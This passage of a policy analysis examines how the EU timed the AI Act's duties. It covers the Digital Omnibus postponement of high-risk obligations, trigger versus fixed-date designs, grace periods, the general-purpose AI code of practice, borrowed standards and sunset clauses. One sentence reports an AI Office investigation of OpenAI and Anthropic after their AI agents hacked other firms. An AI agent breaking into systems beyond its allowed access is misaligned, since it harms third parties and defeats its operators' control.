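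Bilodeau and Slivinski show that the delay can disappear if everyone knows everyone's costs and the benefits end at a known date. Suppose the test will be useless after ten years and both governments discount the future at 10% a year. If the benefits lasted forever, government A would value them at four times its cost, and government B at twice its cost. B would not act after about year three, because too little time would be left to recover its cost, but A would still find it worthwhile until about year seven. After year three, A would therefore have to act alone. B knows this, so it would not act shortly before then either. Repeating this reasoning back to the start shows that A should act on the first day.

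Real governments seldom know each other's costs, particularly the political ones, so some delay is the more realistic prediction. The comparison suggests that governments could shorten the delay by publishing what a rule would cost them and by setting a time limit, which Morath (2011) calls an important instrument for making such games more efficient. A change in circumstances can also end the wait. *Evolving Wars of Attrition* (Gieczewski, 2023) models a contest in which the cost of holding out varies over time, and each side gives in only when conditions have become bad enough for it. The players fight over a prize, so the model fits AI rules only loosely, but it would be consistent with governments that act on AI only after a scandal.

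Governments may also wait to see how someone else's policy turns out. *Experimentation in Federal Systems* (Callander and Harstad, 2013) models two districts that can each try a new policy and copy the other's success. Suppose an experiment costs 0.3 and has a 50% chance of producing a policy worth 1. A district on its own should try it, because the expected benefit of 0.5 exceeds the cost. But if an identical neighbour is already trying, a second experiment helps only if it succeeds and the neighbour's fails. The chance of that is 25%, so the second district does better to wait and copy. Yet the second experiment would be worth 0.5 to the two districts together, more than its cost, because both could use the result. Each district would also rather copy than experiment, so they again face a war of attrition over who goes first.

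*A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion* (Volden, Ting and Carpenter, 2008) compares governments that learn only from their own experience with governments that also learn from each other. Fewer governments experiment when they can watch others do it, according to Wikisum's *Volden, Ting, and Carpenter*, a set of old student notes that its host does not vouch for. This is consistent with Callander and Harstad's model. Both models imply a slow start, followed by copying once the first results are in.

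The evidence for this pattern is weaker than the theory. Volden and colleagues argue that much of the accepted evidence that governments copy each other is equally consistent with governments acting independently. Gilardi (2010) thinks their assessment may be too gloomy, but agrees that learning has been hard to distinguish from competition and imitation.

Melnick (2025), in *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking*, finds that countries' climate efforts rise together over time, whereas simple free-riding would have some countries doing less as others do more. Melnick's explanation is that one country's effort shows others that green policies can be worthwhile. A shared cause, such as cheaper solar panels, could produce the same pattern. Still, the finding is a reason to doubt that governments mainly respond to each other's efforts by doing less themselves.

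Callander and Harstad find two other factors that can reduce waiting. First, districts that want different policies rely less on each other, because a neighbour's result is less useful to them. Second, districts may experiment more if they expect a central government to impose one policy on everyone later, because each wants its own policy to be chosen. Presumably this second effect holds only if the central government picks from policies that districts have already tried, since they have less reason to go first if it might discard all their policies.

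Free-riding also undermines the option value of waiting. A government that waits to see how hiring rules work in practice learns something only if another government adopts such rules, so if they all wait, none gets the information it was waiting for.

### The case for patience

Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (*Harvard Journal on Legislation*, January 2026) defends waiting on broader grounds. He describes a cycle in which people marvel at a new technology, then fear it, then legislate. He argues that legislatures can't gather the detailed, fast-changing information that good rules would need, that the largest companies have the most influence over what legislatures write, and that rules are hard to update once in place. He gives the example of a Mississippi law that requires social media platforms to verify their users' ages. The small platform Bluesky left the state, and Mastodon,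 another small network, said it didn't have the means to comply. He also argues that the general law of fraud, contract and injury already covers most of what new technologies do.

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, makes the same case with option theory in The Dispatch's *Is AI Moving Too Fast or Is Regulation?*. He argues that a regulator always chooses between adopting a rule now and keeping the decision open. State legislators had 444 AI bills pending before the end of January 2025, and Rinehart thinks most states should first check whether existing law is enough. He points to US authorities' cases against Meta over biased housing adverts and against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over unfair algorithms, neither of which needed an AI statute.

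This argument rightly identifies drawbacks of acting early. If rules are as hard to change as Dickinson says, rework is expensive and the break-even wait gets longer. If existing law already prevents half the harm in the hiring example, the new rule prevents only 5 a year, and the break-even wait doubles to 14.4 months.

But Rinehart counts only the flexibility that a regulator loses by acting. While the regulator waits, companies and their customers also make commitments that are hard to undo. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem, now called the *Collingridge dilemma*, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is so embedded in the economy that changing it is slow and expensive.

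The AI Act's grace period has a similar effect. It exempts tools already on sale when the duties begin, so part of the harm from a delay continues after the delay ends. Suppose existing law prevents half the harm, but each year of waiting adds 5 to the later cost of making tools comply. Waiting then costs 10 a year again, and the break-even wait returns to 7.2 months. The disagreement between Dickinson and Collingridge is therefore partly about how much harm existing law prevents and how quickly a product becomes hard to change, both of which a drafter can try to estimate for a particular product.

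History also does not settle whether to wait or act. Many of the overreactions that Dickinson lists concern media, such as novels, comic books, radio and video games, where society could usually tolerate a few years of error in either direction. Asbestos would support acting early, since builders had put it into millions of buildings before most governments banned it, and owners are still paying to remove it.

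Half of Collingridge's dilemma is the ignorance that Dickinson stresses, so he did not conclude that governments should always act early. He advised them to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, both about technologies and about the rules for them. This favours starting early with duties such as incident reporting, which are easy to revise and produce information. A detailed test that companies would have to build their products around can wait longer, provided that the number of products in use does not grow too fast.

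## Choosing when the rule starts to bind

A drafter who delays a duty still has to say when it begins. The options are a fixed date, a trigger with a backstop date, and a pure trigger, which has no backstop.

The choice determines who bears the burden if the awaited decision is late. With a fixed date, companies' duties begin before they have an agreed way to meet them, whereas a pure trigger leaves the people the rule is meant to protect uncovered until the event happens. A backstop shifts the burden from those people to companies on a known day. If the event might never happen, no design can guarantee both that the duty will start and that companies will have six months to prepare with finished standards.

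The EU made this choice for its high-risk duties in the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The Commission proposed a trigger with a backstop, but the legislators replaced it with a fixed date.

### The Commission's trigger

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), dated 19 November 2025, would have set the start in three steps:

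1. The Commission adopts a decision confirming that "adequate measures in support of compliance" are available.
2. The duties start six months later for stand-alone systems, such as hiring tools, and 12 months later for AI built into regulated products.
3. If the Commission has adopted no decision, or has adopted it too late, the duties start anyway on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for products.

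The measures could include harmonised standards, common specifications and Commission guidelines. The proposal did not define "adequate", so the Commission might have started the clock with guidelines alone, while companies were still waiting for standards, or waited for a complete set of measures. Germany objected to this in the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), a collection of member states' written views. If the trigger stayed, Germany wanted stated criteria and a stronger role for the member states, whose authorities would carry out the inspections.

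The trigger also left out late national authorities, which the Commission had blamed alongside late standards in its proposal. Only the compliance tools counted towards the decision, so the duties could have started in a country with nobody to enforce them. Caroli argues in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* that the missing authorities were the more serious problem. Companies can show compliance without a standard, but the Act legally requires an enforcement structure in each member state.

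### Why the legislators chose fixed dates

Parliament's committees wanted fixed dates for predictability and legal certainty, according to *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI*, a report from SCL, a British technology-law society. Several governments gave the same reason in their February comments. Ireland called a fixed timeline essential. Estonia wanted clear dates, but also wanted the Commission to deliver the standards and guidelines early enough before them to leave time to adjust. Germany thought the Commission's idea went in the right direction but would add complexity and prolong uncertainty. It preferred a plain 12-month extension for both groups of systems, which would have started the duties for hiring tools in August 2027.

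Denmark noticed that postponing the whole chapter on high-risk systems would also postpone the Commission's duty to publish guidance on which systems count as high-risk. That guidance was already late, as it was due on 2 February 2026. The final law leaves this duty out of the postponement. A drafter who moves a start date should check whether the change would also delay help that companies need to meet their duties.

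Austria proposed instead that the duties start in August 2026 as planned and only the penalties be delayed. Authorities could meanwhile give guidance or ask a company to correct a fault. The company that sells CV-screening software would have had to do its best without a standard, and it could have been ordered to improve the product but not fined. The legislators did not adopt the proposal. Where authorities already existed, it would have protected some job applicants sooner. It would also have shown which requirements companies could meet without a standard.

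In recital 40, one of the numbered explanations that open an EU law, the European Parliament and Council of the EU kept most of the Commission's reasoning about late standards and authorities but removed the passage on the trigger. They replaced it with a statement that the Commission "should ensure" that support is ready in time, partly to avoid further delays. A recital does not impose a duty of its own, so there is no automatic consequence if the support is late again.

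Business groups did not agree on the design, as the European Parliamentary Research Service reported in a March 2026 briefing:

- SMEunited, which represents small firms, wanted the start tied to harmonised standards and official guidance.
- Connect Europe and GSMA, two telecoms associations, wanted the duties to start a year after the standards were in place.
- CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, wanted the fixed dates that the legislators eventually chose.

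Their members' circumstances may explain the split. A large company can pay specialists to work out what an "appropriate" level of accuracy means, so it mainly needs a date to plan around. But a small company may not realistically be able to comply until someone publishes a method.

BEUC, the European consumer organisation, was concerned about the delay and thought the proposals went far beyond targeted changes. The EU's data protection authorities supported the general aim of fixing problems with the Act's implementation, but opposed the package's proposals to remove a registration requirement and weaken companies' duty to train staff in using AI.

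### Three designs and three arrival dates

The table shows when the duties for stand-alone systems would start under each design, and how long companies would have between the tools' arrival and that date. It assumes that the tools arrive on the first of the month, that the Commission confirms them the same day, and that the telecoms groups' request has no backstop.

| Tools ready | Fixed date (adopted) | Commission's design | A year after standards (telecoms groups) |
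|---|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | 2 December 2027, 9 months to prepare | 1 September 2027, 6 months | 1 March 2028, 12 months |
| October 2027 | 2 December 2027, 2 months | 2 December 2027, 2 months | 1 October 2028, 12 months |
| Never | 2 December 2027, no tools to prepare with | 2 December 2027, no tools | Never starts |

The fixed date and the Commission's design give the same result in two of the three rows. The Commission's trigger could only make the rules start earlier, and only if the decision came before 2 June 2027. The legislators made the backstops the start dates, which removed the chance of an earlier start without changing the latest possible one.

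That chance was probably small if the Commission meant to wait for the full set of standards. If the other main drafts took as long as the first standard, only three of them entered public enquiry early enough for the Commission to cite them by June 2027.

The hiring rule in the earlier example prevents €10 million of harm a year, so starting it in September instead of December would prevent another €2.5 million. If there is a 10% chance of the earlier start, the trigger is worth €250,000 on average. Companies could easily lose more than that by planning for a start that might fall anywhere between January and December 2027. With a 60% chance, the trigger would be worth €1.5 million on average and the choice would be much closer. A trigger with a backstop is therefore most useful when the awaited decision has a good chance of arriving early and the drafter can define the event precisely enough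 to avoid disputes about whether it has happened.

The telecoms groups' request is the only design in the table that always gives companies time to prepare with finished standards. It also gives the people who write the standards control over the start date, and some of the experts on the standards committee work for companies that will have to follow the rules. Under a pure trigger, any delay in the standards postpones the duty, even one caused by an honest disagreement over how to measure bias. A drafter who uses a pure trigger should at least choose an event that the regulated companies cannot delay.

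All of the designs start the duties together. The quality management and accuracy duties start on the same day, even though a company can already follow a harmonised standard on quality management and the accuracy standard has no reported enquiry date. The legislators could have started the quality management duty before the accuracy duty.

### What the postponement cost

The Commission estimates that changing the timeline would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. The duties for stand-alone systems moved by 16 months, so the saving is about €4 million to €13 million a month across the EU. This monthly figure is rough, because the estimate also covers AI in products and was based on the Commission's own version of the timeline.

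The European Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, which could have set an estimate of lost protection against that figure. It argued that the changes were technical and that there were no policy options worth comparing. But a trigger, a fixed date and a delay in penalties alone were different policy options, and the member states compared them within three months. The Commission also expected no change in the Act's effect on fundamental rights, because the same systems would face the same requirements. That is true from December 2027 onwards, but it leaves out the people whom new hiring tools will have rejected by then.

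The delay also lets more products escape the duties after it ends, because of the grace period in Article 111(2) of the Act. This exemption covers a whole type and model of system. The European Parliament and Council of the EU explain in recital 39 that a company that has lawfully sold one unit before the delay ends can keep selling that model without extra certification. If the CV company sells one copy of a new tool on 30 November 2027, it can sell a thousand more in 2029 under the exemption.

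Suppose ten new hiring tools reach the EU market each month and each stays on sale for four years without a significant change. The 16-month postponement exempts another 160 tools, which will spend a total of 640 tool-years on the market. About 533 of those tool-years, or five-sixths, come after the duties start for everyone else in December 2027. These figures exclude tools that were on sale before August 2026, because they would have been exempt anyway.

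The effect may be smaller, since software companies change their products often and a significant change ends the exemption. But the prospect of losing the exemption gives a company a reason to keep an old design, even when a better one would treat applicants more fairly. Both effects depend on what counts as a significant change, and the Commission has said it will issue guidelines on the closely related question of when a modification is substantial.

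Elsewhere the same law treats existing products more strictly. Systems for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, however old they are, so the CV company would eventually have to bring a tool up to standard for a ministry but not for a private employer. Providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text must mark the output as artificial. Those with systems on the market before August 2026 got an extension that ended on 2 December 2026. The Commission had proposed six months, and CCIA Europe asked for a year. Austria, Belgium, Greece, Spain and Poland objected to the Commission's proposal, and the final law allowed four months. A drafter who wants to spare existing products a sudden change can use this second method and give them extra time with a fixed end date.

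### How a change of date became a 41-page law

The new dates for high-risk systems take up a few lines of the Omnibus. Once the Commission reopened the Act, other provisions were open to negotiation too. The final law softens the duty to train staff, simplifies the registration of some systems, moves AI in machinery largely under separate machinery rules, and gives the Commission's AI Office more detailed enforcement powers. It also bans AI systems that produce images of child sexual abuse or sexual images of real people without their consent.

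The ban shows that reopening a law can strengthen it, but the ban also made a law with a deadline harder to finish. In the Council of the EU's collection, Belgium supported the purpose of the ban but did not want it to delay the rest. Finland warned that new prohibitions would push adoption closer to August and that companies needed to know the dates well before then.

Finland's concern proved justified. Parliament adopted its position on 26 March 2026, and negotiators reached a provisional deal on 7 May, according to Digital Policy Alert. They had failed to agree in April, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, and their presidents signed it on 8 July. The law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the old duties would have begun, and entered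 into force on 27 July.

Until the deal in May, companies had no firm basis for ignoring the August date. Those that prepared on time paid for tests and paperwork they did not need for another 16 months, and they may have to redo some of that work when the standards arrive. Others saved that money by betting on a postponement. Companies will remember this, so they may prepare less for the December 2027 deadline than they did for the first one, whatever legislators say about it.

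A separate bill containing only the new dates might have passed sooner. But it would have left its supporters with less to offer in negotiations, and governments that wanted other changes had a reason to keep everything in one package. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, a joint analysis by several European organisations, argues that the Commission should not have reopened the Act at all, when some of the most important safeguards had not yet begun to apply, and should have put its effort into guidance, enforcement and timely standards instead.

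The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo criticises the Omnibus from almost the opposite direction in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026). She thinks the Act demands too much of companies and that its main faults lie in its design. One set of standards has to serve healthcare, policing and education, and too few assessors are competent to check a product under several laws at once. The Omnibus, she writes, "gives everyone more time to remain uncertain". A company that could not comply in 2026 because a standard was missing may still be waiting for it in December 2027.

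Her criticism is strongest where a standard depends on a decision that nobody has agreed to make. If the accuracy standard leaves the pass mark to companies, 16 more months will not add one to the standard. Her criticism is weaker where the work was just unfinished. The first harmonised standard took effect in October 2026, too late for the old date but more than a year before the new one, and several others could follow before December 2027. For those subjects, the delay is working as the legislators intended.

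### Two earlier EU delays

The EU has postponed product rules before, once because standards were late and once because there were too few assessors. The dates in the Official Journal show that the two postponements turned out very differently.

The first case concerns cybersecurity requirements for radio equipment that can connect to the internet, such as phones, smart watches and baby monitors. The Commission adopted them in October 2021 as Delegated Regulation 2022/30, with a start date of 1 August 2024. The standards were not going to be ready, so the Commission postponed the date by one year in Delegated Regulation 2023/2444. It cited three standards on 30 January 2025, which gave manufacturers six months with them before the requirements took effect on 1 August 2025, without a second postponement.

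The Commission attached restrictions when it cited the standards. For example, a manufacturer that let users do without a password could not rely on the presumption of conformity for that part of the product. Some companies therefore needed an outside assessor even though the standards were available.

The Medical Devices Regulation took longer. The EU published it in May 2017, with a start date of 26 May 2020. In April 2020 the legislators delayed the start by a year because of the pandemic. Devices with certificates under the older rules could stay on the market until May 2024, by which time manufacturers were supposed to have new ones. But there were too few assessors to issue them in time, and many manufacturers were not ready. In March 2023 the legislators extended the period again, to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and to the end of 2028 for others, more than eleven years after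 the law's publication.

| Rule | What was missing | Old date | New date | Notice before the old date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio equipment cybersecurity | Standards | 1 August 2024 | 1 August 2025 | 9 months |
| Medical devices, general start | Capacity during the pandemic | 26 May 2020 | 26 May 2021 | 1 month |
| Medical devices with old certificates | Assessors | 26 May 2024 | End of 2027 or 2028 | 14 months |
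| AI Act, stand-alone systems | Standards and authorities | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 9 days |
| AI Act, AI in products | Standards, authorities and assessors | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The radio equipment case went better partly because only three related standards held up the rules, compared with about ten main standards for the AI Act. The Commission had also set the date in a delegated regulation, a type of law it can amend itself unless Parliament or the Council objects, so it could announce the change nine months ahead without a full negotiation. Letting a regulator move a date makes a late decision easier to handle, but it also makes the date less believable, because companies need to persuade only one body to change it. A drafter could limit the power to a single use, with a maximum delay and a minimum notice period.

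The 2023 medical device extension generally gave manufacturers extra time only if they had applied to an assessor by May 2024 and signed an agreement with one by September 2024. The Omnibus has no such condition. Under Article 111(2), a company qualifies if it sold something before the deadline, even if it has taken no steps towards meeting the rules.

### Will one postponement be enough?

Radio equipment is the nearest precedent for hiring tools, since the company checks its own product and mainly needs standards. Its result would be hard to repeat in full, because the Commission would have to cite the remaining standards by early June 2027 to give companies the same six months that radio equipment makers had. The standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging might meet that date or miss it by a few months. Those on accuracy, data and bias would have to progress much faster than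 the first standard did. The Commission will therefore probably have cited only some of the standards by December 2027, which would give companies a reasonable argument for delaying at least some duties a second time.

AI medical devices look more like the second precedent because they need assessors as well as standards. Some of the same assessors are still working to meet the extended medical device deadlines of December 2027 and December 2028, which fall on either side of the AI Act's start date for products. A year's postponement helps only if countries use it to approve enough assessors.

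Any second postponement would have to begin soon to avoid coming as late as the first. The Omnibus took 247 days from proposal to publication. At that pace, the Commission would have to propose another delay by the end of March 2027 for it to reach the Official Journal by 2 December. To give companies the nine months' notice that radio manufacturers had, the Commission would have needed to propose it by the end of June 2026, before the first postponement was complete.

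If the legislators need more time, delaying the whole chapter again would be the worst way to get it, because that would also extend the exemption for existing products. They could instead keep the December 2027 date for every duty with a cited standard and postpone only the others. They could also leave the exemption's cut-off where it is, so that a tool first sold in 2028 would have to meet the postponed duties once they began. And they could follow the medical device rules by offering the extra time only to companies that have already done what they can. The CV company, for instance, could qualify by having a quality management system that meets the one standard it has been able to follow since October 2026.

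## Filling the gap with interim rules

The company that sells CV-screening software may reach December 2027 with harmonised standards for only some of its duties. Developers of general-purpose AI models have had no harmonised standards since their duties under the AI Act began on 2 August 2025, and they follow a code of practice instead. A drafter can also fill such a gap with official guidance, a grace period in enforcement, or standards borrowed from another law.

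| Stand-in | Example | Protection | When the awaited decision arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of practice | The code for general-purpose models | An accepted way to show compliance, without a presumption of conformity | Providers may rely on the code only until a harmonised standard is published |
| Official guidance | Commission guidelines on which models the rules cover | An indication of how the Commission will read the law | The guidance gives way to a court ruling or a change in the law |
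| Grace period | No fines for model developers before 2 August 2026 | No penalties, though the duties apply | It ends on its own date, even if the standard is still missing |
| Borrowed standard | AI Act standards for machinery | A full presumption of conformity | It ends when machinery has its own AI standards |

### The code for general-purpose models

The code has three chapters. Those on transparency and copyright are for every provider of a general-purpose model. The chapter on safety and security is for the few providers whose models may pose "systemic risk", which the Act links to the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations.

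The Act required the code to be ready by 2 May 2025, 92 days before the duties began on 2 August. The Commission published it on 10 July, as Andrews reported for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, so companies had 23 days with the final text. The Commission confirmed the code as an official compliance tool only on 1 August, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

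The code was still much faster to produce than a standard. Drafting took about a year, whereas the first harmonised standard for high-risk systems took 41 months from request to citation. Thirteen independent experts led the work. According to the European Commission, they held three rounds of consultation and received more than 1,600 written submissions. But they did not need the votes of national standards bodies.

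Most large Western developers signed the code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that accepted all of it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. That is fewer than the 26 or so that Kroet (2025) reported on the first day. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show compliance on transparency and copyright in some other way. Meta refused to sign, claiming that the code restricts innovation, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). DeepSeek and Alibaba, two Chinese developers of widely used open models, are not on the list. The Act's duties bind all of these companies whether or not they signed.

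Signing the code mainly changes how the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, checks a company. The office concentrates on whether signatories keep to the code. Other providers must report what they have done instead and explain why it is enough, for instance in a gap analysis that compares their measures with the code's. The Commission warns that these providers may also get more requests for information and for access to their models. When setting a fine, the Commission must take into account the commitments a company made under a code.

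Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories* reports that lawyers at the Irish firm William Fry have questioned how voluntary this is. Their doubt is reasonable, because a company that rejects the code still has to measure itself against it. But Meta's refusal shows that a large company can decline to sign and keep operating in the EU. The gap analysis is useful to a drafter because it gives the authority a common basis for comparing companies without requiring them all to use the same method.

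Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, infers from the requests that the AI Office expects each provider either to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters in another way.

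Companies that sign the code can still be questioned. By mid-October the AI Office was reportedly investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, which both signed the whole code, because their AI agents had hacked other firms. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to those incidents.

### Faster approval, less certainty

Unlike a harmonised standard, the code does not shift the burden of proof to the authorities. A company that follows the code still has to argue that it complies, though it has an accepted way to do so.

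The Digital Omnibus made codes quicker to approve but left this weakness in place. Previously, the Commission could approve a code by implementing act, a binding decision on which a committee of member states votes, and give it "general validity" across the EU. The European Parliament and Council of the EU removed that power because, according to recital 41, codes have limited legal effect and give no presumption of conformity, so formal approval is not strictly necessary. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the relevant duties, taking "utmost account" of the opinion of the AI Board, in which the member states sit, and publishes its assessment.

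This should save time whenever a code changes, but it made little difference to the first code, which companies had already used for a year without an implementing act. Member states lose a formal vote, and companies lose the chance of a firmer legal basis. The European Commission (2024) noted in an early guide to the rules that only EU courts can interpret the Act, so a court could find that a company followed an approved code and still broke the law. A drafter might accept that risk for a text that will be revised every two years, but less readily for one that companies will rely on for a decade.

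The switch from a code to a harmonised standard could also cause problems. Under Article 53(4) of the Act, providers may rely on a code "until a harmonised standard is published", but the presumption of conformity starts only when the Commission cites the standard. For the first high-risk standard, that came 94 days after adoption. If "published" means released by the standards body, providers could lose the right to rely on the code about three months before they gain the presumption. It is also unclear whether a standard on one duty would end reliance on the code for the others. A drafter could avoid both problems by letting providers rely on the code for each duty until, say, six months after the Commission cites a standard on it.

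### The standards nobody has requested

That handover is a long way off. By 21 October 2026 the Commission had not asked anyone to write standards for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service, and there was no sign of a request by early December.

The Act lets the Commission wait before requesting standards for general-purpose models. The Commission must request standards for high-risk systems "without undue delay", but for general-purpose models only "as applicable" (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*). Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* that the Commission chose to test the code in practice first, and that companies might have no legal certainty until at least 2030. That date looks realistic, because if the Commission sent a request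 in January 2027 and the work again took 41 months, the citation would come in June 2030.

Waiting has an advantage here because methods for testing advanced models change quickly, and a standard started in 2024 might have been out of date before anyone could use it. The Commission is also learning while it waits, because companies are applying the code and the AI Office can see which measures work. But it has announced no date or test for deciding when it has learned enough. The drafter in the earlier example made a similar mistake by accepting four short waits in a row, although each of those came with a promised date.

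### Guidance and grace periods

Guidance is the quickest interim measure to produce, but it gives the least protection. The Commission planned guidelines alongside the code to explain when a model counts as general-purpose, when it poses systemic risk and who counts as its provider. Companies needed to know this before they could tell whether the code concerned them.

A company that follows guidance is fairly safe from the body that wrote it. EU courts have held that when the Commission publishes rules on how it will use its discretion, it cannot depart from them in a particular case without good reason. The rules do not bind the courts when they interpret the law.

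The CV company will depend on guidance for one of its duties, which is to monitor its product after sale according to a written plan. The Commission was originally supposed to prescribe a template for that plan, but the Omnibus replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. The European Parliament and Council of the EU say the change gives providers more flexibility. It also means that even if the guidance is on time, the company will have only three months to use it before its duties start.

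A grace period in enforcement, by contrast, leaves the duty in place and changes only the consequences of a breach. The legislators rejected Austria's proposal for a grace period for high-risk systems, but the Act already had one for general-purpose models. Providers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them until August 2026.

The AI Office also promised that if companies signed the code but did not carry out every commitment at once, it would treat them as acting in good faith and would not reproach them for violating the Act. Bristows, a law firm, read this as a willingness to use discretion in signatories' favour. Nobody could be fined that year, so the promise probably mattered most as reassurance that the AI Office would not punish first-year shortcomings later.

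Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have a separate, longer period to comply, ending on 2 August 2027. This is stricter than the exemption for existing hiring tools, which lasts indefinitely unless their design changes significantly.

The year without fines gave companies time to write documents and build processes, and the AI Office time to prepare. Mätzler describes supervision in that period as very cooperative. But the grace period ended on schedule although nobody had yet requested the standards. A grace period with a fixed end therefore works well when companies or authorities need time to prepare, but poorly when nobody has decided what the rule requires.

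### Borrowing another law's standards

The table's strongest stand-in is the one for machinery. Some factory robots use AI to stop the robot's arm when a person comes too close. The Omnibus moved most of the rules for such systems from the AI Act to the EU's separate Machinery Regulation. The Commission must now add AI requirements to that regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. No standards exist for those requirements, and the standards bodies can hardly finish any before the Commission has written the requirements.

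The European Parliament and Council of the EU set out a temporary solution in recital 42 and also wrote it into the Machinery Regulation itself. Until machinery has its own AI standards, a manufacturer that follows the AI Act's harmonised standards, or common specifications under that Act, gets a presumption of conformity with the AI requirements for machinery, which is much better protection than a code gives.

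The interim rule works because the Commission must write the machinery requirements to reflect the AI Act's, so the two sets should match. By contrast, the international management standard ISO/IEC 42001 failed as a substitute in the AI Act because its goals differed from the law's.

Borrowing standards from another law also means waiting when those standards are late. So far the robot maker can borrow only the quality management standard, and nothing on risk management or accuracy. The borrowing lasts "until" AI standards are cited under the machinery law, so citing a single machinery standard on, say, logging might arguably end it for every other subject. As with the code, the drafter could have ended the borrowing subject by subject and given manufacturers some months to switch.

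The Omnibus contains another borrowed presumption, which has no end date. A high-risk system that meets the cybersecurity requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting those of the AI Act, to the extent that its declaration under the Cyber Resilience Act covers them. Having no end date suits a permanent overlap between two laws, because the drafter is not waiting for a better rule.

### How interim rules go wrong

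Interim rules can become permanent without anyone deciding that they should. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, described the EU's GPAI Code of Practice as an aid to compliance while external bodies develop technical standards. More than a year later, nobody had asked an external body to start. Meanwhile, the code is gaining its own institutions and guidance. Signatories have a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the code consistently. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published in October 2026, provides a legal analysis of just one of the code's commitments, with a detailed checklist.

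Each of these additions makes the code more useful and reduces the demand for a standard. Having the code replace the standard may be a good outcome if the code works well, but someone should decide that openly, because without a standard companies would never get the presumption of conformity that the Act offers them.

The people who write the interim rule can also determine what the final one says. The drafting of the code was unusually open, with more than 1,400 participants, but revisions may be less so. The AI Office will share updated texts with signatories, and the taskforce brings the same companies together between revisions. If the Commission eventually requests a standard, the experts who write it will probably start from the code, because the largest developers already follow it. A group that lost an argument over the code in 2025 may therefore find it hard to reopen in 2029.

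Finally, companies may have to do their compliance work twice. Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI had fitted its safety, security and transparency work to the code shortly before enforcement began. Under the commitment that the Commission analysed in October, a developer divides responsibility for risk into four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A company that has assigned staff and budgets to those roles would have to reorganise if a later standard divided the work differently.

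An interim rule can be worth adopting even if companies later have to redo some of the work. Suppose an interim accuracy test for hiring tools costs companies €8 million to adopt and prevents €5 million of harm a year. If the final standard lets companies reuse three-quarters of the work, €2 million is wasted, and the test is worthwhile if the gap lasts longer than about five months. If they can reuse only a quarter, €6 million is wasted, and the gap has to last more than 14 months. So a drafter expecting a short gap should limit the interim rule to work that companies will be able to reuse, such as keeping records and measuring error rates for different groups of applicants.

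### Do expiry dates and reviews lead to revision?

To keep an interim rule from becoming permanent, drafters can give it an expiry date, often called a *sunset clause*, or require a review by a certain time. The code has only a review requirement, which is the weaker option. The AI Office will review the code at least every two years, so the first review is due by July 2027, but nothing happens automatically if the review finds problems or comes late.

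EU competition law offers a useful test of expiry dates. It bans many agreements between companies, but *block exemptions* protect whole types of agreement that meet set conditions. Like a harmonised standard, an exemption tells companies what they can safely do. The Commission gives each one an expiry date, and the Official Journal shows what happened to four of them:

| Exemption | What the Commission did at expiry |
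|---|---|
| Distribution agreements | Replaced it in 2022 with revised rules that also cover online platforms |
| Car repair and spare parts | Extended it in 2023 for five years, essentially unchanged |
| Insurance | Let it lapse in 2017 |
| Shipping consortia | Extended it in 2014 and 2020, then let it lapse in 2024 |

Of the six decisions, one led to a rewrite, three to an extension and two to the exemption ending. An expiry date therefore did not guarantee revision, but it forced the Commission to decide each time. Four exemptions are a small sample, and the Commission could renew or replace them on its own. A parliament that has to pass a new law before a deadline may find it easier to extend the old one.

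Reviews of a rule that has no expiry date can go on for years without changing it. The EU's 1985 directive on liability for defective products required the Commission to report on it every five years. The Commission published five reports between 1995 and 2018, but legislators did not replace the directive until 2024. Until then it was disputed whether software counted as a product. The one earlier amendment, which added unprocessed farm produce in 1999, followed the crisis over mad cow disease. That crisis did more to change the directive than the regular reports did, although the reports may have helped bring about its replacement.

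The details of an expiry clause can also cancel its effect. The AI Act lets the Commission amend parts of the law for five years, until August 2029, but these powers renew automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before they expire.

Automatic renewal is too weak for an interim rule, and automatic expiry may be too harsh. If the code lapsed in 2029 without a standard to replace it, developers would keep all their duties but lose the accepted way to meet them. A middle course is to let the Commission extend the code once, for a limited period, and only after publishing an evaluation and either requesting standards or explaining why it will not.

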